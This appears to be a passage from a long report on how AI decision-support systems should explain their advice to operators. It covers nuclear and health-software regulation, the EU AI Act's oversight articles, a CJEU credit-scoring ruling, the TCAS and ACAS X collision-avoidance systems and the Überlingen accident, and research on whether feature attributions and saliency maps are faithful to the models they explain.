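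The National Health Service in England has long had two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. Both require a record of hazards and a documented argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither prescribes a form of explanation, but if a hospital lists "doctor follows wrong advice" as a hazard and names the on-screen explanation as the safeguard, it should have evidence that the safeguard works.

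### Nuclear power

British nuclear operators must show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the consultancy Adelard to examine how AI could fit into this regulatory system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is advisory. It quotes a 2024 paper by ONR and its Canadian and US counterparts, which warns that operators may either distrust an AI system or trust it so completely that they stop checking it.

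Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software, so any case for using one must rest mainly on the wider system, including the people who supervise it. If the safety case relies on an operator to catch the AI's errors, anything that helps the operator do so is part of the plant's protection.

The consultants therefore consider an explanation appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and they say that current explainable AI does not meet this standard. This is probably too sweeping for models built from decision trees. The consultants themselves consider these models easier to explain, and a program can calculate their Shapley weights exactly.

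Adelard separates software that provides information from software that gives advice. An operator can usually verify information by other means, such as reading a gauge, but the reasons for advice are much harder to check. Even with information, the operator may not notice what is missing. An operator can catch a wrong pressure in a summary of plant data by checking the gauge, but if the summary omits a slow rise in temperature, nothing on the display will prompt the operator to look for one. Partial explanations carry the same risk because they omit things by design.

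#### Human supervision

Adding a supervisor does not by itself make a system safe. The consultancy Adelard points out that the supervisor, like a safety driver in a self-driving car, has to recognize when to intervene and then bring the system to a safe state in time. Adelard also warns that organizations often include a person as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they may have had no easy way to spot.

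The consultants describe three forms of supervision. With a human in command, the system acts only on request and only on specified tasks. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in all decisions or the key ones. With a human on the loop, the system works by itself while a person watches and can step in. The consultants consider a human in the loop the most realistic form for nuclear work, and suggest a human in command for more critical uses or while a system is new.

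Operators also need tools they can use when they suspect an error. Adelard recommends logs, a way to trace results back to the data, and controls for correcting an output or returning to an earlier trusted state. It also says that operators should be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. This ability matters most when the model is opaque, because an operator who can work out the answer independently can find an error without knowing how the model produced its output.

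Another option is to use the AI to check the operator's decisions. The operator decides as before, and the software gives an alert if its answer is different. The operator then needs an explanation only when the answers differ, and so has much less to read.

Adelard's report lists the meaning of explainability in nuclear operations as a topic for future research, along with ways to help operators detect AI errors "beyond explainability". It therefore has no counterpart to EASA's ten objectives for end users.

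### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers many sectors and places its main safety requirements on high-risk systems. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, under which an AI system can be high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness or deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

#### Interpretation and oversight

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the person or organization that uses the system, such as a hospital. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording does not require every high-risk system to explain each result.

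Interpreting a model's output requires less information than explaining it. A doctor can interpret "12% risk of returning to the hospital within 30 days" by knowing what the model predicts, for which patients, and how accurate it has been, without knowing why it gave this patient 12%.

Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that the people who oversee it, including operators, can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations.

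In its guidance, the FDA treats automation bias as a reason to doubt that a clinician will check urgent advice, while Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to make the person overseeing the system aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, because a doctor who knows about the bias can still lack the time or the facts to reject a particular recommendation.

#### Explanations to affected people

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for an explanation if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure. Agent Liability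 EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right does apply when a human makes the decision with AI advice.

Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which has an odd result in medicine. A patient could use the article to question a decision based on emergency triage software, which the annex lists, but not a doctor's decision based on a diagnostic system that is high-risk only as a medical device.

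#### Dates as of December 2026

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the AI Act's requirements. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk systems under Annex I, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
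| Article 86 | Decisions based on most Annex III systems | August 2, 2026, but with no clear effect yet |
| Article 108 | Future aviation rules | July 27, 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not yet apply to any system. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain subject to the high-risk rules. Their manufacturers have until August 2028 to comply.

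The start date of Article 86 is less certain. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text on dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also says that August 2, 2026 remains the general start date, except for provisions with their own dates. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2, 2027. A hospital could answer a request for an explanation today by arguing that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet, and the amended dates do not settle whether that argument would succeed.

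The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A diagnostic product that private clinics bought in July 2028 could therefore stay in use without meeting Articles 13 and 14, as long as its design does not change significantly.

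The European Union also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which determines whether some systems are high-risk. The component's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system that only assists users or improves efficiency does not qualify. For example, software that suggests remedies for overloaded power lines may be a safety component if the company selling it markets it as protection against dangerous failures. A company that markets similar software purely as a way to save engineers time could argue that Articles 13 and 14 do not apply, even though the engineers might rely on the advice just as much.

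### The credit-scoring case

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has addressed what an explanation must contain more directly than the AI Act does. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She wanted to know how the rating had been calculated. The CJEU ruled on February 27, 2025, in Case C-203/22, that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (summarized in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

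The EU's general data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step provides this, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2025). This point is in paragraph 59 of the judgment (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*).

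The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court also suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. In such a contrastive explanation, the company might tell a customer that it would have accepted her if she had paid two earlier bills on time.

A company cannot automatically refuse the request by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

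The ruling concerns credit scoring and people affected by decisions, so it does not govern what a cockpit or hospital display shows its operator. A customer reads the explanation after the decision and may spend a week preparing a challenge, while a pilot reads it beforehand and may have only a minute. Few customers know how to judge a credit model as a pilot knows how to judge a runway. The ruling supports the general point that a complete account can fail as an explanation. It does not justify leaving out whatever a company finds inconvenient, because the short version must still describe what the company actually did.

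### Which tests a short summary can meet

EASA, US device law, the AI Act and the CJEU each set a different test, and a short summary of an opaque model satisfies some of these tests better than others.

| Test | Where it applies | Can a short summary of an opaque model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit for the context | EASA's guidance for aviation | Yes as to length and timing, but EASA gives no method for showing that the summary is valid |
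| Independently reviewable | US exemption for clinical software | Sometimes, if the clinician has time and other evidence; not for urgent decisions |
| Interpretable by the user | AI Act, Article 13 | Usually, if users also know what the output means and when it is unreliable |
| Concise and intelligible | Case C-203/22, for people affected | Yes in form, but the content must also match the procedure actually applied |

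Article 13 is probably the easiest test to meet because a user can interpret an output without knowing why the model produced it. The brevity part of EASA's test is also easy to meet. But a designer could pass both tests with a readable summary that gives the wrong reasons for the output, unless someone also checked the summary against the model.

The second part of the CJEU's test makes it harder to meet, although an opaque model does not always fail it. A company can change one fact about the customer, rerun the model and truthfully report the result, but this covers only the changes it tried. Reasons that a language model writes after the decision would need similar testing before anyone could say they described the procedure.

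Independent review is the hardest test for a short summary to meet by itself, because the clinician must check the advice against something other than the model's own account. For the antibiotic recommendation, the clinician could use the patient's test results and the treatment guideline. If an opaque model predicts a complication from a pattern that no doctor recognizes, the clinician may have no such evidence, and even a well-written summary cannot supply it.

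## The argument for giving operators less than the full reasoning

A short summary rarely lets an operator review the advice independently, so a designer who could show the full reasoning needs a good argument for showing less. That argument has five premises:

1. The operator needs enough information to judge whether to follow the advice.
2. Time and attention are short.
3. Detail beyond that need costs attention and can make the decision worse.
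4. Developers and certifiers establish the model's general reliability before use, so nobody has to argue for it again in the cockpit.
5. Certifiers and investigators still have fuller records.

Therefore a summary is the right explanation at the point of use.

The argument does not support every summary. A display that showed only the most favorable fact about an airport would save time, but the captain could not judge the advice from it.

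### Enough to judge, in the time available

An operator can judge a recommendation without seeing all the reasoning behind it, because this is different from checking a calculation. For example, a captain who knows that an airport's only long runway is closed can reject the airport without knowing how the software ranked it.

How much a captain needs to see depends partly on whether the advice is surprising. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports interviews with four experienced pilots, who wanted reasons especially when a suggestion differed from what they expected. One said the reason would help him decide whether he or the system was right. This favors giving a short explanation by default and more detail on request. However, a captain who shares the system's mistake will see no need to ask, so the system has to show evidence against its advice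 without being asked.

Operators have much less time in some tasks than in others. When an airliner's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) calls for a maneuver, the pilots should start it within five seconds. A crew whose destination airport closes an hour before arrival can usually spend several minutes deciding what to do. Designers can also create the time pressure. The runway assistant at Alicante, for example, carries out a change unless the controller soon objects. In that case, giving the controller more time may be better than shortening the explanation.

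The interviewed pilots said they did not read every number on their instruments. One checks only that the hydraulic pressure is in the green range and does not care whether it is 260 or 280 bar. Four pilots are too few to establish how much detail is too much, but the green range is a good example of what to keep, because it shows when something is abnormal without making the pilot read the exact figure.

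A short message can still be unclear. Older versions of TCAS sometimes announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization, cites a study that found 15 such cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. The current version of TCAS announces "Level off, level off" instead. This has the same number of words but is harder to misunderstand, although it sometimes requires a stronger maneuver than necessary.

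### What general reliability leaves unsettled

The main difficulty with the argument is that a summary designed around normal cases may omit the fact that would reveal an error. The captain has to judge each recommendation because some errors get through testing.

Suppose the diversion display always shows runway length, weather and fuel, because these decide most airport rankings. One night, the recommended airport will close its runway for repairs at 22:00, and the aircraft will arrive at 22:15. The display shows three true and favorable facts but omits the closure, which will prevent the crew from landing there.

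Whether the full reasoning would help depends on how the error arose. If the software had the runway's closing time but converted it to the wrong time zone, a careful reader of the full reasoning could find the mistake. If the software never receives closure notices, even a complete and faithful account of its reasoning would not mention the closure, and the reader would have to notice the omission. A standing note that the system does not check runway closures would then be shorter and more useful than the full reasoning.

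Defenders of short explanations can reply that general reliability still gives the captain a good starting point. Bayes' rule shows how to combine it with evidence about a single case:

P(bad | sign) = P(sign | bad) P(bad) / [ P(sign | bad) P(bad) + P(sign | good) P(good) ].

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 recommendations are bad, so P(bad) is 1%. The display could show a sign, meaning some fact about the case, such as a planned landing close to a runway's closing time. If this sign occurs in 50 of the 100 bad cases and 99 of the 9,900 good ones, then 50 of the 149 recommendations with the sign are bad, and the chance that the advice is bad rises from 1% to about 34%. If "long runway" is equally common in good and bad cases, showing it leaves the chance at 1%.

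Testing before use can establish the 1% figure, and the crew does not need to see how the developers arrived at it. But the summary helps the crew recognize wrong advice only if it includes facts that are more common when the advice is wrong. A ranking of factor weights would put first the facts that contributed most to the recommendation, and these may not be the same facts.

A designer can therefore start with the ways the advice could go wrong and look for a fact that would reveal each one. The display can stay brief by showing such a fact only when it is abnormal, like a pressure outside the green range. Designers also need to test the summary on bad recommendations. If the system is right 99% of the time, a trial with 100 typical flights will include about one bad recommendation, so pilots could like the display without ever having needed it to catch an error.

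This approach covers only failures that someone has foreseen. To catch other failures, operators depend on their own knowledge, other instruments and the chance to investigate further. The argument therefore supports giving operators a summary that reveals known types of error and lets them ask for more detail.

### Collision avoidance as a precedent

Aviation already relies on a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that gives crews instructions without reasons. When another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" and highlights that aircraft on a display. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", and marks the vertical speeds to fly. The crew can see roughly where the other aircraft is, but not why climbing is better than descending.

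Engineers have access to the reasoning behind a TCAS advisory. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the main steps. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both figures are small, it models a climb and a descent, each beginning after a five-second delay, and selects the direction that gives more separation. It then selects the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

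Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft (UK CAA, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*). Obedience matters because TCAS calculates each advisory on the assumption that the crew will comply. In simulated encounters based on European traffic, the risk of a near collision was 2% of the risk without TCAS if both crews obeyed, and 23% if only one did (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*).

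#### How ACAS X selects an advisory

A newer system, ACAS X, replaces most of the handwritten rules with tables computed by optimization. European authorities approved the version for large aircraft in March 2025, according to EUROCONTROL.

In the 2012 design, engineers first divide the possible situations into as many as 10 million states, which describe the positions and speeds of the aircraft. They then estimate how likely each state is to lead to each other state, depending on the advisory and how the pilot responds. Finally, they assign a very high penalty to a near collision and a small one to an advisory, so that the system avoids unnecessary alerts. Reversing an advisory also has a penalty.

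A method called dynamic programming works backwards from the time of a possible collision. For each state s, it calculates the lowest expected cost J(s):

J(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ].

Here a is an action, such as advising a climb or giving no alert, and C(s, a) is its immediate cost. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and the sum runs over every possible next state. Suppose a near collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 10. If the chance of a near collision is 1% without an advisory, giving no alert has an expected cost of 100. If advising a climb would reduce the chance to 0.2% and advising a descent would reduce it to 0.4%, their expected costs are 10 + 20 = 30 and 10 + 40 = 50, so the best action is to advise a climb.

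In 2012 the full calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Once per second, the aircraft's software estimates the current state and uses the table to find the best action, but the pilot hears only an instruction such as "Climb, climb".

Like Project Bluebird's Falcon agent, ACAS X falls between chosen and forced partiality. Its engineers can state every cost and probability and inspect any entry in the table, but nobody could read through all the possible futures used to compute an entry. Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For instance, when two aircraft are level at almost the same altitude, the optimized system may delay its alert. Kochenderfer and colleagues could explain the delay afterwards. Waiting can show which aircraft will end up higher, so the system is less likely to give an advisory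 it later has to reverse.

The designers also adjusted the system so that its advice would need less explanation. They tried to limit reversals and advisories that make one aircraft cross the other's altitude, because these can confuse pilots or make them distrust the system.

#### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reports that a controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev crew to descend.

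Seven seconds after the controller began speaking, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS had advised a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The controller, who did not know about the advisories, repeated his instruction to descend. The Boeing crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

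The Tupolev crew had two opposite instructions, and only the controller's came with a reason, which was crossing traffic. The BFU thinks his references to the traffic strengthened the crew's belief that his instruction was necessary. If so, a true reason helped persuade them to continue a fatal maneuver. The controller then gave the wrong position for the Boeing, and the pilot in command probably searched the wrong part of the sky. That detail did harm because it was false, so it is weak evidence that accurate detail does harm.

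The most useful missing fact was that the Boeing's crew had an instruction to descend. The investigators could not determine why the pilot in command followed the controller, but they say he may not have known that TCAS normally issues complementary advisories. A message such as "other aircraft descending" might have changed his mind. A full account of the calculation would probably not have helped, since the crew had only about 35 seconds between the advisory and the collision.

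The climb advisory was sound and the crew rejected it, so the accident does not show how a summary performs when a system's advice is wrong. With a diversion display, the greater worry is that the crew will accept a bad recommendation. The investigators recommended a clear duty to obey TCAS, consistent rules and better training, because in their view a pilot facing an advisory has "no better basis" for the decision. They did not ask for fuller explanations in the cockpit.

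#### A flaw in a certified system

The Boeing crew died even though they had obeyed TCAS. In principle, TCAS could have reversed its advisories once the Tupolev descended, but the version on board would not do so while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. EUROCONTROL had predicted problems with this reversal logic, and analysts had developed a correction in 2000, two years before the accident (EUROCONTROL, *SIR Final Report*, 2004).

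Zeitlin and colleagues estimated the risk the flaw created in European airspace when both aircraft had TCAS. The dangerous situation arose about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour and led to a collision with probability 4.6 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, or one every four years at the traffic levels of the time. This exceeded the accepted certification limit for catastrophic events. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on two events at one airline, but it weakens the premise that reliability is established before use. EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012) gives December 1, 2015 as the deadline for airlines to install the corrected version on existing aircraft in Europe.

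The same history supports keeping fuller records. Analysts found more cases in radar data, pilot reports and data from aircraft, and because TCAS follows written rules, they could identify the condition that prevented a reversal. No reasonable cockpit display would have shown that condition to the Boeing's crew in time. The records helped later crews, but they could not replace information that a crew needed that night.

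#### Obeying and judging

Collision avoidance is a poor model for most decision support because it leaves little to the operator's judgment. The BFU calls TCAS semi-automatic. The system selects the maneuver, and the pilot's task is to carry it out. The investigators even thought that using the traffic display to assess the situation independently was incompatible with the system's design.

The crew still has to use some judgment, but little of it concerns the system's reasoning. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby terrain take precedence over a TCAS advisory, according to *Use of TCAS* by RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group for the Americas. Authorities ranked these dangers in advance, so the crew does not have to weigh them in the moment.

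Almost none of the reasons for obeying TCAS apply to a diversion. The crew usually has more time and may have information that the software lacks, such as a passenger's medical condition. Rejecting the recommended airport also does not defeat a maneuver that another aircraft has begun. TCAS therefore shows that it can be reasonable to withhold a system's reasoning from an operator who has only seconds and no better information, but not that a captain choosing between airports needs equally little explanation.

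### Training as explanation in advance

Crews can learn some reasons before a flight. British guidance on collision avoidance training covers the theory of operation first, then operating procedures and responses to each type of alert (UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*). A pilot who has learned that advisories are complementary can infer from "Climb, climb" that the other crew probably has an instruction to descend, so the display does not need to repeat this on every flight.

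Training can also cover what a system ignores. For example, *TCAS RA Reversal* points out that TCAS does not take the controller's clearance or the pilot's intentions into account. Knowing this helps a pilot understand why an advisory may contradict a controller.

But a reason taught in a classroom may not come to mind in an emergency, and training cannot replace an explanation if it leaves the crew with two incompatible rules. The Tupolev pilots had completed a TCAS course without any simulator practice. The Boeing pilots had practiced in a simulator, but not with an advisory that contradicted a controller. Training objectives from 1997, quoted by ICAO (2022), the United Nations aviation agency, already said that pilots should follow TCAS in such a conflict. The Tupolev's manual prohibited maneuvers opposite to an advisory, but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding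 collisions.

Operators need practice in following advisories, even when they are clearly required to obey them. Zeitlin and colleagues reviewed data from the airspace around Boston and found that most pilots did not respond to advisories both promptly and correctly.

Training works best as a substitute for explanation when a system has few possible outputs and the reasons for them rarely change. TCAS has a small set of commands, and crews can rehearse each one. A diversion system may recommend any of hundreds of airports, in many combinations of weather, fuel and technical faults. Training can teach crews what the system generally prioritizes and what it overlooks, but not why it recommends a particular airport on a particular flight. A software update can also make earlier training wrong, so crews need to learn about any change in how the system ranks airports.

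### Trade secrecy

A company may also shorten an explanation to keep competitors from copying its software. This is a legitimate commercial interest, but a weaker reason than the crew's lack of time, because it does not depend on what the operator needs and would apply even if the crew had time to read the full explanation.

Secrecy can undermine the other argument for brevity. If a company also withholds the full reasoning from certifiers and investigators, they cannot check the summary or find out later what it left out. The company can usually protect its interests by giving them the details in confidence. It should still tell crews about limits that affect safety, such as the system not checking for runway closures, which it can do without publishing the code.

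Companies can sell collision avoidance equipment without keeping its decision rules secret. Four companies sell current TCAS equipment, and all of them use the same logic, which industry bodies have standardized (EUROCONTROL). Companies may have more to lose from disclosing a learned model they spent years developing, but that risk gives the captain no reason to trust a shorter explanation.

### What the pilots' associations ask for

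The European Cockpit Association (ECA) describes the pilot as an independent decision-maker and the "safety conscience" of air transport (*Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*). In December 2025 it published a joint position with IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations.

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, ECA and IFALPA say that AI should present pilots with options, "never a fixed outcome". They want pilots to be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them, and to decide which option to use, if any. They reject efforts to promote trust in AI as a "branding exercise" and want trust to result from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training.

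They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what an operator saw at any time. This matters if a display changes its level of detail with the workload. The recorded inputs might show that the software had the runway's closing time, but not whether the crew saw it.

These demands allow short explanations. A display could show three airports, the main reasons for each and a confidence level, and open the full comparison with one tap. But the associations repeat the ECA's objection to "black box" systems, and that objection rules out opaque models in safety-critical uses.

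Taken literally, the demand for options would also rule out a single command such as "Climb, climb". That would be a mistake in collision avoidance, where two crews choosing freely could both descend. The demand makes more sense for diversions and other decisions in which the pilot has time and relevant knowledge. The associations have an interest in the outcome because they represent people whose authority is at stake. But their argument also follows from the pilot's responsibility for the flight, since a captain cannot fairly be held responsible for a choice without the means to judge it.

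### When nobody has a fuller account

The five premises support chosen partiality much better than forced partiality.

| Premise | If a fuller account exists | If nobody has one |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has enough to judge | Developers can check whether the summary omits a decisive fact | Developers can test for omissions but cannot compare the summary with a full account |
| Time is short and extra detail has a cost | This is a reason to shorten the account | This does not justify the missing account |
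| Reliability is established before use | Certifiers can inspect the reasoning and test the results | Certifiers depend much more on test results |
| Fuller records remain | Investigators can recover the reasoning | Investigators can replay the case but may not learn the reasons |

To defend forced partiality, a company would need evidence that the summary matches the model's behavior. It could change the facts named in the summary and see whether the recommendation changes as expected. It would also need stronger evidence of reliability, especially for rare conditions, because nobody can check the model's reasoning for errors.

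Extensive testing can provide some of that evidence. Developers have run billions of simulated flight hours with ACAS X, according to *ACAS X* by MGHPCC, a computing center in Massachusetts. A simulator can easily record whether two aircraft came too close, but there is no equally clear measure of whether a diversion succeeded.

Simulation results also depend on what the designers include. In 2012 an early version of ACAS X reduced the simulated risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS, but it issued 38% more advisories during approaches to parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced the extra advisories to the model used in the optimization, which did not explicitly represent such approaches. The engineers could find the cause because they had written that model. An opaque network could have a similar weakness despite a good average result, and the cause would be much harder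 to find.

The operator would also need independent evidence, such as current airport notices, and a safe alternative if the advice failed the check. Finally, the company would have to show that the opaque model outperforms a readable one by enough to justify the extra risk.

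## Whether a summary is true to an opaque model

A summary of an opaque model can be plausible, meaning it sounds convincing, without being faithful to what determined the model's output. A pilot can judge plausibility from the display alone, but judging faithfulness requires testing the model.

Suppose a diversion model trained on one airline's past flights mainly learned to favor airports where that airline has a maintenance base. The display explains a recommendation with "long runway, good weather". Both facts are true and most captains would accept them, but the model would have recommended the same airport with a shorter runway and worse weather. The faithful explanation, "the airline has a maintenance base there", would rightly sound odd to a crew with a sick passenger, because it reveals a bad reason for the recommendation. If the company chose between the explanations by asking pilots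 which they preferred, it would probably choose the unfaithful one.

Nobody has a list of an opaque model's real reasons to compare an explanation with, so researchers measure faithfulness indirectly.

### Agreement with a simpler model

Developers usually judge a simple stand-in from model induction by its agreement with the opaque model, meaning the share of test cases in which the two give the same output:

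agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[ g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) ],

where f is the opaque model, g is the stand-in, n is the number of cases, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

For example, the stand-in for a model that picks diversion airports might be the rule "choose the nearest airport with a long enough runway and good weather". The developers test the rule on 1,000 past cases, and it picks the same airport as the model in 970. The 1,000 cases include 50 emergencies, and all 30 mismatches are among those.

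| Kind of case | Number | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Emergency | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The 97% is correct, but a crew with an engine fire needs to know the agreement rate in emergencies, which is 40%. The overall figure also depends heavily on the mix of cases. If half the test cases had been emergencies, the same rule and model would have agreed only 70% of the time. Developers therefore need to measure agreement separately for each condition that matters, and to collect enough examples of the rare ones. With only fifty emergencies, the estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

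The display could also apply the rule to the current flight and withhold the explanation if the rule picks a different airport from the model. This would prevent some false explanations but leave the crew without an explanation in 30 of the 50 emergencies. In the other 20, the rule and the model may have picked the same airport for different reasons.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a real example of this problem. COMPAS is proprietary software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that correlate with race. Similarly, large airports tend to have both long runways and good rescue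 services, so a rule based on runway length could match the output of a model that uses only rescue services. Their results would differ only at an unusual airport, such as an old military airfield with a long runway and no fire crew.

### Removing or changing the named inputs

A more direct test is to change the input that the explanation cites and run the model again. If the display gives good visibility as the decisive factor, a tester can change visibility to poor and see whether the recommendation changes.

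The tester has to choose the new value carefully. A blank or a zero may create a case unlike any in the training data, and the output may change because the case is strange. Remove and Retrain avoids this by deleting the supposedly important inputs from the training data as well and retraining the model. If performance hardly drops, the inputs were probably not very important, or others could replace them. But the retrained model may work differently from the one in the aircraft. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds that people often use explanation methods when they have no access to the underlying model.

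Redundant facts can also mislead a tester. The earlier diversion rule requires a long runway (R) and either good visibility (V) or a working landing system (I). When all three are true, changing only V or only I has no effect. A tester who changed one fact at a time would conclude that neither V nor I matters, but changing both reverses the recommendation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and describes the same effect inside neural networks, where other components compensate when researchers disable one. Testing combinations would help, but 200 inputs have 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples.

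Despite these difficulties, such tests could help a manufacturer meet EASA's objective that explanations be valid, at least for the changes it tried.

### Correct weights that answer another question

A weight can be correct by its own definition and still mislead the captain, because it averages over many possible changes when the captain wants to know the effect of a particular one. When R, V and I are all true, visibility has a Shapley weight of 1/6. If the landing system then fails, that weight rises to 1/2, and fog alone is enough to overturn the recommendation. A captain who remembered the 1/6 would still treat visibility as a minor factor.

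*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects a large family of methods, including SHAP, which is based on Shapley weights, and Integrated Gradients, which is common for neural networks. These methods are complete, meaning the weights add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the weight it would have had alone.

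To see where the trouble comes from, suppose two models score an airport on a single input, the minutes of spare fuel the aircraft will have on arrival, with a baseline of zero.

| Spare fuel | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 50 minutes | 8 | 12 |
| 60 minutes (tonight) | 10 | 10 |
| 70 minutes | 12 | 8 |

Both scores are 10 points above the baseline, so any complete method has to give fuel a weight of 10 in both models. Yet ten more minutes of fuel would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B. Model B could be reasonable, since extra fuel makes an aircraft heavier and its landing longer. A captain who sees "fuel: +10" cannot tell which model produced it.

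Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. They treat the reader of the weights as someone testing a hypothesis, such as "more fuel would lower the score". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting this behavior when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model doesn't. In the worst case, a reader who relies only on the weights faces the limit

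specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for each. The theorem requires inputs that can take many values, so the true-or-false airport rule only illustrates the problem. It also requires a flexible family of models, such as neural networks. Linear models are not flexible enough, and for them these weights do reveal how the output will change.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the weights that explanation methods gave to inputs to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the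 case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

Their suggested remedy is to run the model many times on slightly different inputs. In one of their examples, a program must find out whether changing ten inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, a single input would need only about five runs, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method works best for narrow questions. A program can easily check what happens if the landing system fails at one airport, but a full account of how 200 inputs interact would take far too many runs.

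### Explanations that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, one of EASA's examples of an explanation for engineers, depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This erased everything the network had learned, so its maps should have changed completely, but the maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same.

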